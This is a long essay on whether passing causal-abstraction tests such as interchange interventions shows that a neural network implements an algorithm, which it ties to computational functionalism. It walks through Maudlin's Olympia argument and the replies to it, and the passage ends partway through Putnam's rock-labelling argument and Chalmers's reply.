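# Counterfactual robustness of verified abstractions and the Olympia argument

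## Implementing an algorithm and testing for it with interchange interventions

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between those units, and nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. Interpretability researchers try to recover that method, and one of their main tools is a causal test. They propose an algorithm, change something inside the network while it runs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies it should. If a network passes such a test on some collection of inputs, does it carry out the algorithm in the sense that a computational theory of consciousness needs?

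The Stanford AI Lab gives a simple illustration of the test. A network adds three numbers correctly, and the proposal is that it adds the first two, holds the third separately, and then combines them. The first sum should be 4 on 1, 3 and 5, and 9 on 4, 5 and 6. The tester then runs the network on 1, 3 and 5 again, but overwrites the internal state that supposedly holds the first sum with its value from the other run. If the proposal is right, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. This is the correct total for neither set of numbers, so the network's ability to add correctly does not easily explain it. One such result is evidence for the proposal. Agreement on *all* inputs would show that the internal state plays the role of the first sum, but nobody can try all inputs for anything much larger than a toy network.

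### What a computational theory of consciousness needs

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, for there being something it is like to be the system. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived a list of "indicator properties" from neuroscientific theories of consciousness and assessed AI systems against it. They adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes the question tractable because researchers can look for a computation that a theory names. A follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), treats the indicators as reasons to raise or lower one's credence that a system is conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and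 AI* uses a weaker version, on which the right computation is sufficient, and contrasts it with biological naturalism, on which consciousness needs a living substrate. Both versions let one infer that a system is conscious from the premise that it carries out the right computation, so it matters a lot whether that premise is true.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns against confusing this view with functionalism in general, on which mental states depend on functional organisation of some kind, computational or not. The computational version is itself ambiguous. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out that "the right computation" could mean the right mapping from inputs to outputs or the right algorithm. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, return the same sorted list by different steps. Testing behaviour is enough if only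 the mapping matters, but if the algorithm matters, it is useful to look inside the network.

A physical system implements a computation when it really carries that computation out. The mathematical theory of computation deals with abstract objects, and how a physical system relates to one of them is a further question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes. Someone could write down the exact physical state of a cooling cup of tea at each second and label those states, in order, with the successive states of a chess program in the middle of a game. If such a labelling were enough for implementation, the tea would be playing chess, and so would everything else in the room. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concedes that this defeats any functionalism with a free choice of labels, since whether a thing was conscious would then depend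 on who was describing it. The paper therefore requires the computation to belong to the system's own organisation. David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a more specific answer, that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

Causal structure involves counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had something been different. A program covers many cases, and any single run uses few of them. The chess program has replies to moves that the opponent never makes. The tea does not, because it is false that it would have entered the state labeled as the right reply if the opponent had moved a knight. Requiring the right counterfactuals therefore excludes the tea, as intended. But one objection to computational functionalism that Campero and colleagues list is that computation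 involves counterfactuals and consciousness does not. On this view, it is hard to see how a pain that someone feels now could depend on what would have happened in some other case. Tim Maudlin's Olympia argument (1989) develops this objection.

### Causal models and the mirroring condition

The metaphor "mirrors" leaves unclear what has to match what. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replaces it with a definition that researchers can check, using a theory called causal abstraction.

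The theory starts from causal models. A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the variables it depends on. Input variables depend on no other variables. If the dependencies contain no cycles, one can compute every variable's value by working forward from the inputs. Run(M) denotes the complete assignment of values that results from running model M.

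Their main example is a circuit for a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. Two identical shapes next to two identical faces count as a match, and so do two unlike shapes next to two unlike faces. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this; pigeons have not shown that they can. The circuit has four binary inputs, A1 to A4, and three further variables:

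- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If B2 is held at 1, A3 and A4 no longer matter, because B2 no longer depends on them. The downstream mechanisms stay the same, so C now copies B1. The theory uses hard interventions to express counterfactuals about the inside of a system, such as what C would have been if B2 had been 1.

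Now take two causal models of the same thing. The low-level model L is the network, with a variable for every unit. The high-level model H is the algorithm that someone claims the network implements. Connecting them takes an alignment map, a rule that says which internal states of the network correspond to which values of the high-level variables. The map has to do two jobs. It translates complete states of L into complete states of H (call this part τ), and it translates interventions on L into interventions on H (call this part ω). The condition is then

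τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every low-level intervention i in the permitted set. The left side says: intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result up into the terms of the algorithm. The right side says: translate the intervention first, and run the algorithm with it. Both routes must end in the same place. H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if this holds for a map of a particularly plain sort, one that sorts the network's units into separate clusters, assigns one cluster to each high-level variable, and ignores whatever is left over.

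The tea fails this. Its labels match one actual history, and the condition covers interventions too.

What the condition requires depends largely on which interventions are in the permitted set. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full mathematics and, in applying it to networks, leaves the alignment map undefined for any cluster state that no input produces. If an experimenter forced a unit to a value of a million, and no input produced that value, the condition would place no constraint on the outcome, because the map would not translate that value into anything in the algorithm.

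### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard present a hand-built network for which the same-different circuit is a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The first hidden layer takes differences within each pair:

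- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of H1 and H2 can be positive, and their sum is the absolute difference |x1 − x2|. Call that p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair q. The four units of the second hidden layer then hold ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit weights these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

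y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The output is zero when the two relations match (C = 1) and positive when they do not (C = 0). With binary inputs, p and q can each be only 0 or 1, so four combinations of p and q cover everything the network can do.

| p (first pair) | q (second pair) | Sum before the final ReLU | Output y | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
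| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

This matches the circuit's behaviour exactly. The minus signs on the last two weights matter because with plus signs the bottom row would come out at 1.98, and the network would give the wrong answer for every input with two unlike pairs.

Correct outputs show only that the network behaves like the circuit. The alignment map relates their internal structure by matching each input with its counterpart, B1 with the cluster {H1, H2}, and B2 with {H3, H4}. B1 is 1 when H1 and H2 are equal. H1 and H2 can never both be positive, so they are equal only when both are zero, which means the two inputs were the same. The map ignores the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

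An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its values from another run. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while fixing part of its internal state to the value it takes on a second input, the source, then does the same to the high-level model and compares the outputs.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input is (0, 1, 0, 0). The base's first pair matches and its second pair differs, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. The source's first pair differs, so B1 = 0. Replacing the base's B1 with the source's changes C in the circuit from 0 to 1, because B1 and B2 are now both 0.

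In the network, the base run sets the first hidden layer to (0, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.01. The source run has H1 = 0 and H2 = 1. Writing those two values into the base run gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so p = 1 and q = 1. The second hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), the weighted sum is −1.98, and ReLU turns that into 0. An output of 0 means C = 1, so the network matches the circuit.

There are 16 possible binary inputs, so there are 256 ways to pair a base with a source. All 256 swaps succeed for both B1 and B2, because H1 and H2 affect the rest of the network only through their sum p. Any source sets p to 0 or 1, q keeps its own value of 0 or 1, and the table above already covers every combination. In 128 of the swaps, the base and the source agree about the variable, so the circuit predicts no change and the test is undemanding. In the other 128, the circuit predicts a flip, and the flip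 occurs.

This network also suits the method better than most. Each cluster depends on its own pair of inputs, so putting the source's first pair into the base run gives the hidden layer the same state it would have on a spliced input. In the example, the network also reaches the state (0, 1, 1, 0) when it is simply run on the input (0, 1, 1, 0). This makes it a *natural internal state*, one that the network reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. In a trained network, an interchange intervention is not guaranteed to produce a natural state.

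### Scoring the test

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. The same-different network scores 100% for both middle variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues run the same test on a larger, related network that handles three shapes instead of two binary values. This network has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 single swaps for each middle variable and 531,441 swaps that replace both variables at once from two different sources. They confirm with code that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network in all these cases.

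The score depends on both the network and the alignment map. If we match B1 with H1 alone in the small network, leaving out H2, the swap worked through above fails. H1 is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, and the output stays at 0.01 where the circuit predicts a flip. Across all 256 pairs, 176 swaps succeed, or about 69%, even though the network is unchanged and still solves the task perfectly. This combination of perfect behaviour and imperfect interchange accuracy is familiar, and the Stanford AI Lab presents it as a reason to use the stricter score, since ordinary behavioural tests would miss the difference.

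The score also depends on the set of tested inputs, from which the experimenter draws bases and sources. Formally, it is an average over a probability distribution on interventions, which someone has to choose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says a perfect score means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. That is right if "possible" means possible within the tested set. The distinction hardly matters for the small network, because the tested set contains all 16 possible binary inputs. It matters more for a language model, where the tested set is a small fraction of what people might type.

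The accuracy score also tests less than the definition requires, because it compares only outputs, while the mirroring condition compares complete states of the high-level model. An intermediate variable could therefore have the wrong value without lowering the score, as long as the error didn't change the output on any tested input.

### Finding the alignment by rotation

Hand-built networks keep each variable in its own group of units, but in trained networks a single unit usually helps represent several variables, and each variable is spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny example to show how misleading this can make the results of a test that swaps whole units.

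Their network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so that H1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20° and H2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°. The output is H1 + H2 − 1.8, and a positive number means true. The network gets all four cases right. Suppose we match the algorithm's first input variable with H1 and run an interchange with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm outputs true when its first variable is set to true. In the network, H1 goes from −0.34 to 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means false, and the test fails.

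But nothing is wrong with the network, because its hidden layer contains both variables at an angle to the units. Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees makes its two coordinates equal to the two inputs. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again, the output is 0.08, which means true.

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduce, learns the angle. It works like this:

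1. Pick a hidden layer, and decide how many coordinates each high-level variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs with the same matrix.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to shrink the mismatch.

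The network's weights never change during this, and neither does the algorithm. The search moves only the alignment.

They tested the method on a network that had learned the same-different task from examples, with random vectors as the objects. In the first hidden layer, which had 16 units, a learned rotation using 8 of the rotated coordinates reached an accuracy of 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both equality relations. A brute-force search over groups of whole units reached at most 0.60. These scores are on the data used to learn the rotation, so they show how good a fit exists more than how well it generalizes. Still, the method did not fit every hypothesis it was given. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step, never scored above 0.55, with chance at about 0.50.

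Even when a variable gets a perfect score, it can be unclear what it represents. In a second experiment, the same researchers took BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Using the rotation, they found a variable for whether one word entails the other (dog entails mammal, say), again with an accuracy of 1.00. They then searched inside that variable with a second rotation and found something that behaved like the identity of one of the words, with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. They concluded that the network was storing the two words side by side and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the same-different network, which had also scored 1.00 in the first round, gave an accuracy no better than chance, which suggests that its equality variable does represent equality.

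### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard allow rotations in their account of implementation, along with much more general changes of variables. They define a *translation* as any one-to-one redescription of the low-level variables. It loses no information and can be arbitrarily complicated; rotating a layer by 20 degrees is a simple example. A high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that system. Their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", is that a system implements a computation *only if* the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system.

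They offer this principle first as a necessary condition, so it is compatible with further requirements. Some philosophers hold that there is no computation without representation, and would add that the internal states must represent the right things. Others might want to limit which translations count as fair.

A necessary condition can only rule things out, and a failed swap counts only against a particular alignment. The "and" network failed under the obvious alignment but passed under another. Showing that a network does *not* implement an algorithm would therefore require showing that every alignment fails, which nobody does by running swaps.

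A computational functionalist who wants to call a network conscious on the strength of such tests needs passing them to be sufficient for implementation, not just necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard are also inclined to accept that it is sufficient, because an abstraction shows where to intervene to control the system and gives true answers about what would happen if one did, which is what they want from a causal explanation. They also report reasons against this view, including a proof that, under mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be fitted to any network that performs the task by some translation. And they worry that, because researchers learn an alignment on a narrow set of examples, the variable they find may exist only on those examples.

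That may be tolerable for predicting what a network will do on more examples of the same kind. But a claim about consciousness depends on which counterfactuals consciousness involves, and functionalists disagree about that.

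## Maudlin's Olympia argument

If a system must have the right counterfactuals to implement a program, a cup of tea doesn't count as playing chess. But if consciousness depends on computation, the same requirement means that whether a system is conscious now can depend on parts of it that are doing nothing now. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness* in the *Journal of Philosophy*, describes an imaginary machine in which nearly all the parts are like that, and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. His argument doesn't depend on tea or rocks implementing every program. Maudlin assumes, as Klein points out in *Computation, Consciousness, and "Computation and Consciousness"*, that restrictions on counterfactuals deal with that problem, and he objects to their implication that inactive parts can matter to consciousness.

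### The three theses

Maudlin works with Turing machines, which he takes to be the most general case. A Turing machine has a tape divided into addresses that each hold a symbol, a head that reads and writes one address at a time, and a set of internal states. Its machine table lists, for each state and each symbol the head might read, what the machine would write, where the head would move and which state the machine would enter next. Maudlin's examples of conscious states include a tickle, a toothache and pondering the fact that ice is made of water.

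He argues that these three claims cannot all be true:

- Sufficiency: for any conscious state there is some program, some tape and some sequence of machine states such that anything running that program on that tape, through that sequence, has the conscious state while it does so.
- Necessity: a physical system has a conscious state only if one can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
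- Supervenience: the physical activity going on at a time fixes the experience at that time, so two systems with exactly the same activity throughout a period have the same experience throughout it, if they have any.

Sufficiency is the central claim of computational functionalism, so a functionalist cannot reject it without giving up the view. Necessity is a weak demand, since any nontrivial computation satisfies it. But without it, something with no interesting computational structure could have a toothache, so computation would not be what makes things conscious.

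The supervenience thesis is not part of the definition of functionalism. Functionalists already accept a weaker thesis, that physically identical brains have identical experiences, because physically identical brains also have the same computational structure. The supervenience thesis goes further and says that whatever is present but inactive makes no difference to experience. Maudlin's case for it starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam has a toothache at 12:05, it seems natural that what Sam's brain is doing at 12:05 accounts for it. Stimulating a part of the brain produces a pain at the time of stimulation, and electrical recordings of the brain track what kind of mental activity is going on at the time. A pain is also complete while someone feels it, which makes it hard to see how an object with no causal contact with the brain could add it or take it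 away. Maudlin uses only this last point, that putting an inert, unconnected object near a system cannot create or destroy an experience in it.

### Building the machine

Maudlin asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" To run a program on a tape, a machine has to pass through the right states, and its head has to visit the right addresses in order and make the right changes. If the tape had been different, the machine would also have to have done the right thing at that step and at every later one. With two symbols, the possible histories can double at every step. Olympia is meant to show that a machine can support all those counterfactuals without being very active, as one would expect it to be.

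Maudlin rules out trivial implementations of a computation. Otherwise, someone could say that a rock on a table is in state 1 from 12:00 to 12:01 and in state 2 for the next minute, so that it changes state without doing anything. He therefore requires machine states to be physically meaningful and transitions between them to be physical activities. Tape addresses must be distinct objects whose contents depend on their own physical condition, and neither the machine's state nor the tape's state may be defined in terms of the other.

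The construction works for any program and any finite run, so a program that adds 1 to a binary number can stand in for whatever program a functionalist thinks produces a toothache. It begins at the units digit in a state called "carry". If it reads 1, it writes 0, moves to the next digit up and stays in carry. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and halts. Starting from 011 (3), it changes the units and twos digits to 0 and the fours digit to 1, leaving 100 (4).

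Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the program. He imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, though silicon or protein would work equally well. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, where full means 1 and empty means 0. The head reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it.

Next, Maudlin picks one run on one starting tape and rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them on that run. Klara gets a map of the changes, so it can still find every address and computes exactly what it did before. For the run from 3, the units trough goes on the left, then the twos, then the fours. If a program returns to an address, Maudlin puts a trough at each point in the row where the run uses that address and joins these troughs with a pipe, so that they share one water level. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound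 Mind* (Scurfield, 2005), an online restatement of the argument, describes a run that visits addresses 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The row for this run has six troughs, with pipes joining the two for address 1 and the two for address 2. On the chosen run, Klara's head now moves only to the right, one place at a time.

For this run, most of Klara's work is unnecessary. An armature, a moving arm with a hose, can make the same changes as it travels from left to right. Where Klara would drain a trough, the builder leaves a rod sticking out, and the armature knocks it to open the drain. Where Klara would fill a trough, the hose fills it, and where Klara would leave one alone, a barrier diverts the water. For the run from 3, the armature drains two troughs and then fills a third, so the troughs end up holding 4.

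It does this whatever the troughs hold at the start. Begin with 5 and the answer is 4. Begin with 0 and the answer is 4. The armature computes a constant function, and it adds 1 correctly only when the number happens to be 3. (In Maudlin's own drawing the armature leaves some troughs untouched, so their final contents still depend on what was in them. He notes that extra rods and open hoses would fix this without affecting anything else.)

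In *Conscious Computations*, a 1993 reply, Hardcastle finds it strange to call the armature unresponsive, since it fills an empty trough that has no barrier and knocks out a stopper that protrudes. But the builder sets the stoppers and barriers in advance to suit one run. The data are the water levels, and the armature moves the same way whatever they are.

So the armature alone is not running the program, and by the necessity condition it is not conscious. It lacks the required counterfactual behavior, which Maudlin supplies by adding parts that do nothing on the chosen run.

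Maudlin attaches a float to each trough, and a latch holds the float at the height the water will have when the armature arrives on the chosen run. The latch opens as the armature arrives and closes again before the armature changes the water level. On the chosen run, every float is already at the right height when its latch opens, so no float moves. If the water in a trough is at a different level, its float rises or falls. The latches are useful where pipes join troughs, because the water level there can change before the armature arrives, and a free float would move too soon.

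If the run has steps 0 to N, Maudlin then builds N + 2 copies of Klara, each with a small block of wood jamming its gears. N + 1 of the copies are frozen in the states Klara would be in at steps 0 to N, one copy per step, with each head in that step's trough. A chain connects each step's float to the block in that step's copy. If the float moves, it pulls the block out, the copy starts running, and another chain stops the armature. The remaining copy is frozen in the state that comes after step N, and it starts if the armature completes its trip, so that a longer program can continue. The run from 3 has three steps, so it needs four copies, and the last does nothing because the program has halted.

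The whole assembly is called Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Suppose the troughs hold 5, which is 101 in binary. The units trough is full, as it would be on the chosen run, where the input is 3, so its float stays still and the armature drains the trough. The twos trough is empty, but on the chosen run it would be full. When the latch opens, its float drops, the armature stops, and the copy frozen at that step starts up in the carry state. The copy reads 0, fills the trough and halts. The troughs now hold 110, which is 6.

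A machine table describes states, so Maudlin also has to define Olympia's. Olympia is in a given state if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is passing over the trough for a step at which Klara would be in that state. The armature's position counts as a machine state because the floats and copies give each position the right relations to all the other states in the table. Simply declaring it a state would not be enough. With the chosen tape, Olympia passes through the right states and makes the right changes, and with any other tape, a copy takes over at the first trough where the contents differ from what the chosen run would have found there. Every entry in the table is therefore true of Olympia, and Maudlin thinks that is all being programmed consists of.

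Some replies deny this. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia does not compute, because computing requires the input to be an active cause and Olympia's input isn't one. Colin Klein, in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, allows that Olympia computes but classes it with Turing's O-machines, which get some of their results from an "oracle" instead of working them out. Olympia would then not undermine arguments about Turing machines proper. If either reply works, a system can satisfy the whole machine table and still not be running the program in the sense that matters for consciousness. That would concede much of Maudlin's point, since functionalists would have to explain what the extra condition is.

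### The contradiction

Let π be a program that is supposed to produce a toothache when run on a certain tape, and let Olympia be built around that run. When Olympia runs, the armature crosses from left to right, draining and filling troughs, while the latches open and close. The floats stay still, the chains hang slack, and the gears of every copy of Klara are motionless.

1. Olympia is running π on the right tape. By sufficiency, it has a toothache.
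2. The only physical activity is that of the armature, the water and the latches.
3. Unhook the chains and take the copies away. The activity is the same, so by supervenience the toothache is still there.
4. Without the copies, what remains performs no nontrivial computation. By necessity, there is no toothache.

The fourth step of Maudlin's argument follows from the functionalist's own necessity condition, and Maudlin has no view on how complicated a conscious thing must be. Standish (2016) says in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that Olympia is too simple to be conscious. This common reading makes the argument look weaker than it is.

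Standish also gives a simple example of the gap the argument relies on. One program applies "or" to two registers and another applies "and". If both registers hold the same value, the two programs leave the machine in the same state. They differ only in what they would have done with unequal values. A theory that ties experience to programs has to distinguish the two, but the physical activity on that run isn't enough to determine which program was running.

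Other thought experiments try to get the same result by cutting connections. Arnold Zuboff imagined severing the links between a brain's neurons and stimulating each neuron when it would have fired anyway. Bruno Marchal's 1988 movie graph argument, as Standish describes it, films a network of artificial neurons at work, cuts some of the links, and projects the film back onto the network so that the neurons fire as before. Maudlin thinks functionalists have a good answer to Zuboff. Once the links are cut, it is no longer true that neuron B would have stayed silent if neuron A had, so the brain no longer runs the program. He designed Olympia to block this answer by keeping all the counterfactuals true but making them depend on parts of the machine that stay inactive during the run.

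A functionalist could keep sufficiency and supervenience and give up necessity. This avoids the contradiction but implies that the bare armature has a toothache. Hardcastle reaches a similar position. Her reply begins with a water machine that can multiply any two numbers but only ever receives pairs in which one number is zero. It only ever drains tanks, and the parts that would handle other numbers stay idle. She says that Maudlin's reasoning would make a computational account of multiplication impossible, which is absurd. She answers that a particular act of multiplying depends on present activity, while running a multiplication program also involves what the machine would have done with other inputs. Applied to consciousness, this implies that the simple hose machine has the experience, although it is not a conscious system. She accepts the same for leaves that the wind briefly blows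 into a copy of her waking brain state. Accepting these implications avoids Maudlin's conclusion, but it isn't clear what role computation still plays in the account.

### Small changes to idle parts

Maudlin expects most resistance at the third step. A critic might say that removing a vast amount of clockwork does change the physical activity, or that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in activity. Maudlin dismisses the second objection because it would let anyone satisfy the supervenience thesis by definition. Even a dualist could say that a difference between two souls is automatically a difference in physical activity.

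He also gives an example, which he credits to Kevin Kelly. A ball rolls down a deterministic pinball table, hitting some pins and missing others. If we remove a few pins that the ball never comes near and release it again in the same way, it follows the same path, the same pins deflect it, and a physicist would explain the path the same way. Yet some counterfactuals have changed, because a different push would have sent the ball to where those pins used to be. Counterfactuals can therefore change without any change in the process, since they also depend on parts of the table that the ball never meets.

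Two further cases make the change to Olympia so small that it is very hard to call it a change in activity. Suppose Olympia runs on the chosen tape and is then reset. Before it runs again, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, touching nothing. If a float pulled out one of the wooden blocks, the gears would turn a little, hit the metal and jam. No float moves on this run, so nothing touches the metal. But Olympia no longer supports the right counterfactuals, so the functionalist has to say that the toothache has gone.

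In the other case, the chains slowly rust on their own while Olympia repeats the same run. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap before pulling out a block. Nothing else changes at that moment, and the armature moves across exactly as it did the time before, but the toothache has to stop.

With the adding program, the cases compare as follows.

| Machine | What moves on the run from 3 | Result from 3 | Result from 5 | Runs the program? |
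|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klara | Gears and head | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Armature and floats, no copies | Armature and latches | 4 | 4 | No |
| Olympia | Armature and latches | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Olympia with second blocks | Armature and latches | 4 | 4 | No |
| Olympia with weakened chains | Armature and latches | 4 | 4 | No |

A program might also handle some counterfactual inputs and break on others, as Maloney (1999) observes in *Re: Implementation*, a post to an online mailing list. Suppose we hang the extra piece of metal only in the copy at the fours trough. The machine then adds 1 correctly to every number from 0 to 6 and fails only on 7. A functionalist who thinks that the second blocks remove a toothache needs to say whether this one does, and if not, how many it would take.

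Maudlin then turns to brains. Suppose researchers can record every neuron, and two recordings of the same person show the same neurons firing at the same rates and in the same pattern. The researchers would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. But suppose that, after the first recording, someone cut a synapse at neurons that did not fire during either recording. The counterfactuals are then different, so the functionalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second. A functionalist might think that the relevant program is coarse enough to survive the loss of one synapse, but it is still odd to have to leave the possibility open. Campero and colleagues report Klein's related observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have happened. Disabling only neurons that were going to stay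 silent anyway seems unlikely to make someone unconscious.

Maudlin also tries, less convincingly, to turn the functionalists' favourite argument against them. They often ask us to imagine replacing a brain's neurons with silicon ones, one at a time, and to agree that the mind would survive. Maudlin says that this intuition tacitly relies on supervenience, by which it shouldn't matter whether neurons or chips carry the same pattern of impulses. If an untouched piece of metal can abolish a toothache, we can't know what copper wire might do. But in the version he quotes, from Zenon Pylyshyn, each chip keeps the whole input-output function of the neuron it replaces, so it would have responded correctly to other signals had they arrived. A functionalist can therefore appeal to the silicon brain without assuming that only activity matters.

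### What Maudlin leaves open

Maudlin completely rejects the argument that a clockwork machine with hoses obviously couldn't feel pain. He finds it as incomprehensible how impulses in neurons produce a toothache as how pulses of water in pipes could, so he gives no weight to intuitions about windmills and old beer cans. He calls a computer that completes one cycle every thousand years odd, but he doesn't consider it a reason to reject sufficiency.

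Maudlin also rejects John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man who understands no Chinese produces answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. If the man ran a program for toothaches, nobody would expect his tooth to hurt. Any pain would belong to a separate subject, and so might any understanding of Chinese.

Silicon and hydraulic brains therefore remain possible. Experience could depend on the pattern of electrical activity, or more abstractly on the pattern of causal interaction, whatever carries it. On the second view, pipes could replace axons. Olympia has neither pattern, so it is no objection to either view. It is relevant only to a theory that also drops the requirement that something actually pass between the parts and keeps just the counterfactual connection. On such a theory, a slack chain transmits information to a blocked copy of Klara if the block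 would have come out had the water been different, but not if the chain would have snapped.

Maudlin thinks the problem extends beyond consciousness. He admits that it is easier to accept that intelligence and understanding depend on idle parts, since they look more like dispositions than a toothache does. But people exercise intelligence on particular occasions. If we build an Olympia around one run of a problem-solving program, moving the metal pieces a few centimetres would turn an intelligent solution into a stupid one, even though every step stayed the same. This case is weaker than the toothache, because whether someone solved a problem intelligently could plausibly depend partly on how they would have handled a slightly different one.

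Maudlin concludes that running a program cannot be *sufficient* for having a mind. Computational structure may still be necessary, and he says explicitly that nothing in the argument makes counterfactuals irrelevant to consciousness. If a system does have to run a certain program, he adds, the nature of its physical activity must also directly support the program's counterfactuals. In a brain, the processes that produce behaviour are closely tied to the structure that would have produced different behaviour. Olympia separates them, which takes a vast amount of extra machinery. Maudlin compares it to a film, where a projector lights up a series of still frames to create an illusion of movement. The armature passes the frozen copies of Klara in the same way, and he thinks that a purely computational theory provides no way to distinguish the illusion from the real thing.

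He does not work out what "directly" requires. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to, by having active parts support the counterfactuals. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, by contrast, keeps the requirement that Maudlin attacks, that a system make the right transition from every state and input the program allows, including those that never occur.

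## The view that every counterfactual of the program counts

One reply to Maudlin is to accept the result he finds absurd, that idle machinery can determine whether a system has a toothache. On this view, a system runs a program only if the whole machine table is true of it, including the rows that the present run never uses. This is hard to believe, and the main reason to believe it anyway is that weaker requirements seem to count rocks as running programs.

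### Labelling a rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers sets out the argument and answers it in his 1996 paper *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam starts with automata that take no input.

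A traffic light changes once a minute, from red to green to amber and back to red. Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep reaching it. We can therefore divide the states a rock passes through from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven ranges, one for each minute, and call them r1 to r7. If we define "red" as being in r1, r4 or r7, "green" as r2 or r5, and "amber" as r3 or r6, the rock goes red, green, amber, red, green, amber, red, just as the light does. Putnam's own example alternates between two states, but the method works for any number.

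Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go from r1 to r2. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. Putnam argues that each state determines the next, but he takes as given everything that acts on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "r1 or r4 or r7" isn't a real state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such states, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

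The labelling does even worse once the automaton has inputs. Suppose the light has a sensor, and the light moves to the next colour if the signal is on and keeps its colour if the signal is off. Suppose too that the signal reaches the rock but doesn't alter the stages the rock goes through.

| Minute starting | Rock | Light if the signal stays on | Light if the signal is off during 12:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
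| 12:00 | r1 | Red | Red |
| 12:01 | r2 | Green | Green |
| 12:02 | r3 | Amber | Green |
| 12:03 | r4 | Red | Amber |

The same labelling has to work for both runs, but r3 would have to mean amber in the actual run and green in the counterfactual one. If we relabel r3 as green, the labelling fails on the actual run instead. The original labels fit only the actual run because we chose them to match it. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam reproduces a *trace* of the automaton, the states it goes through on one run, and not its structure.

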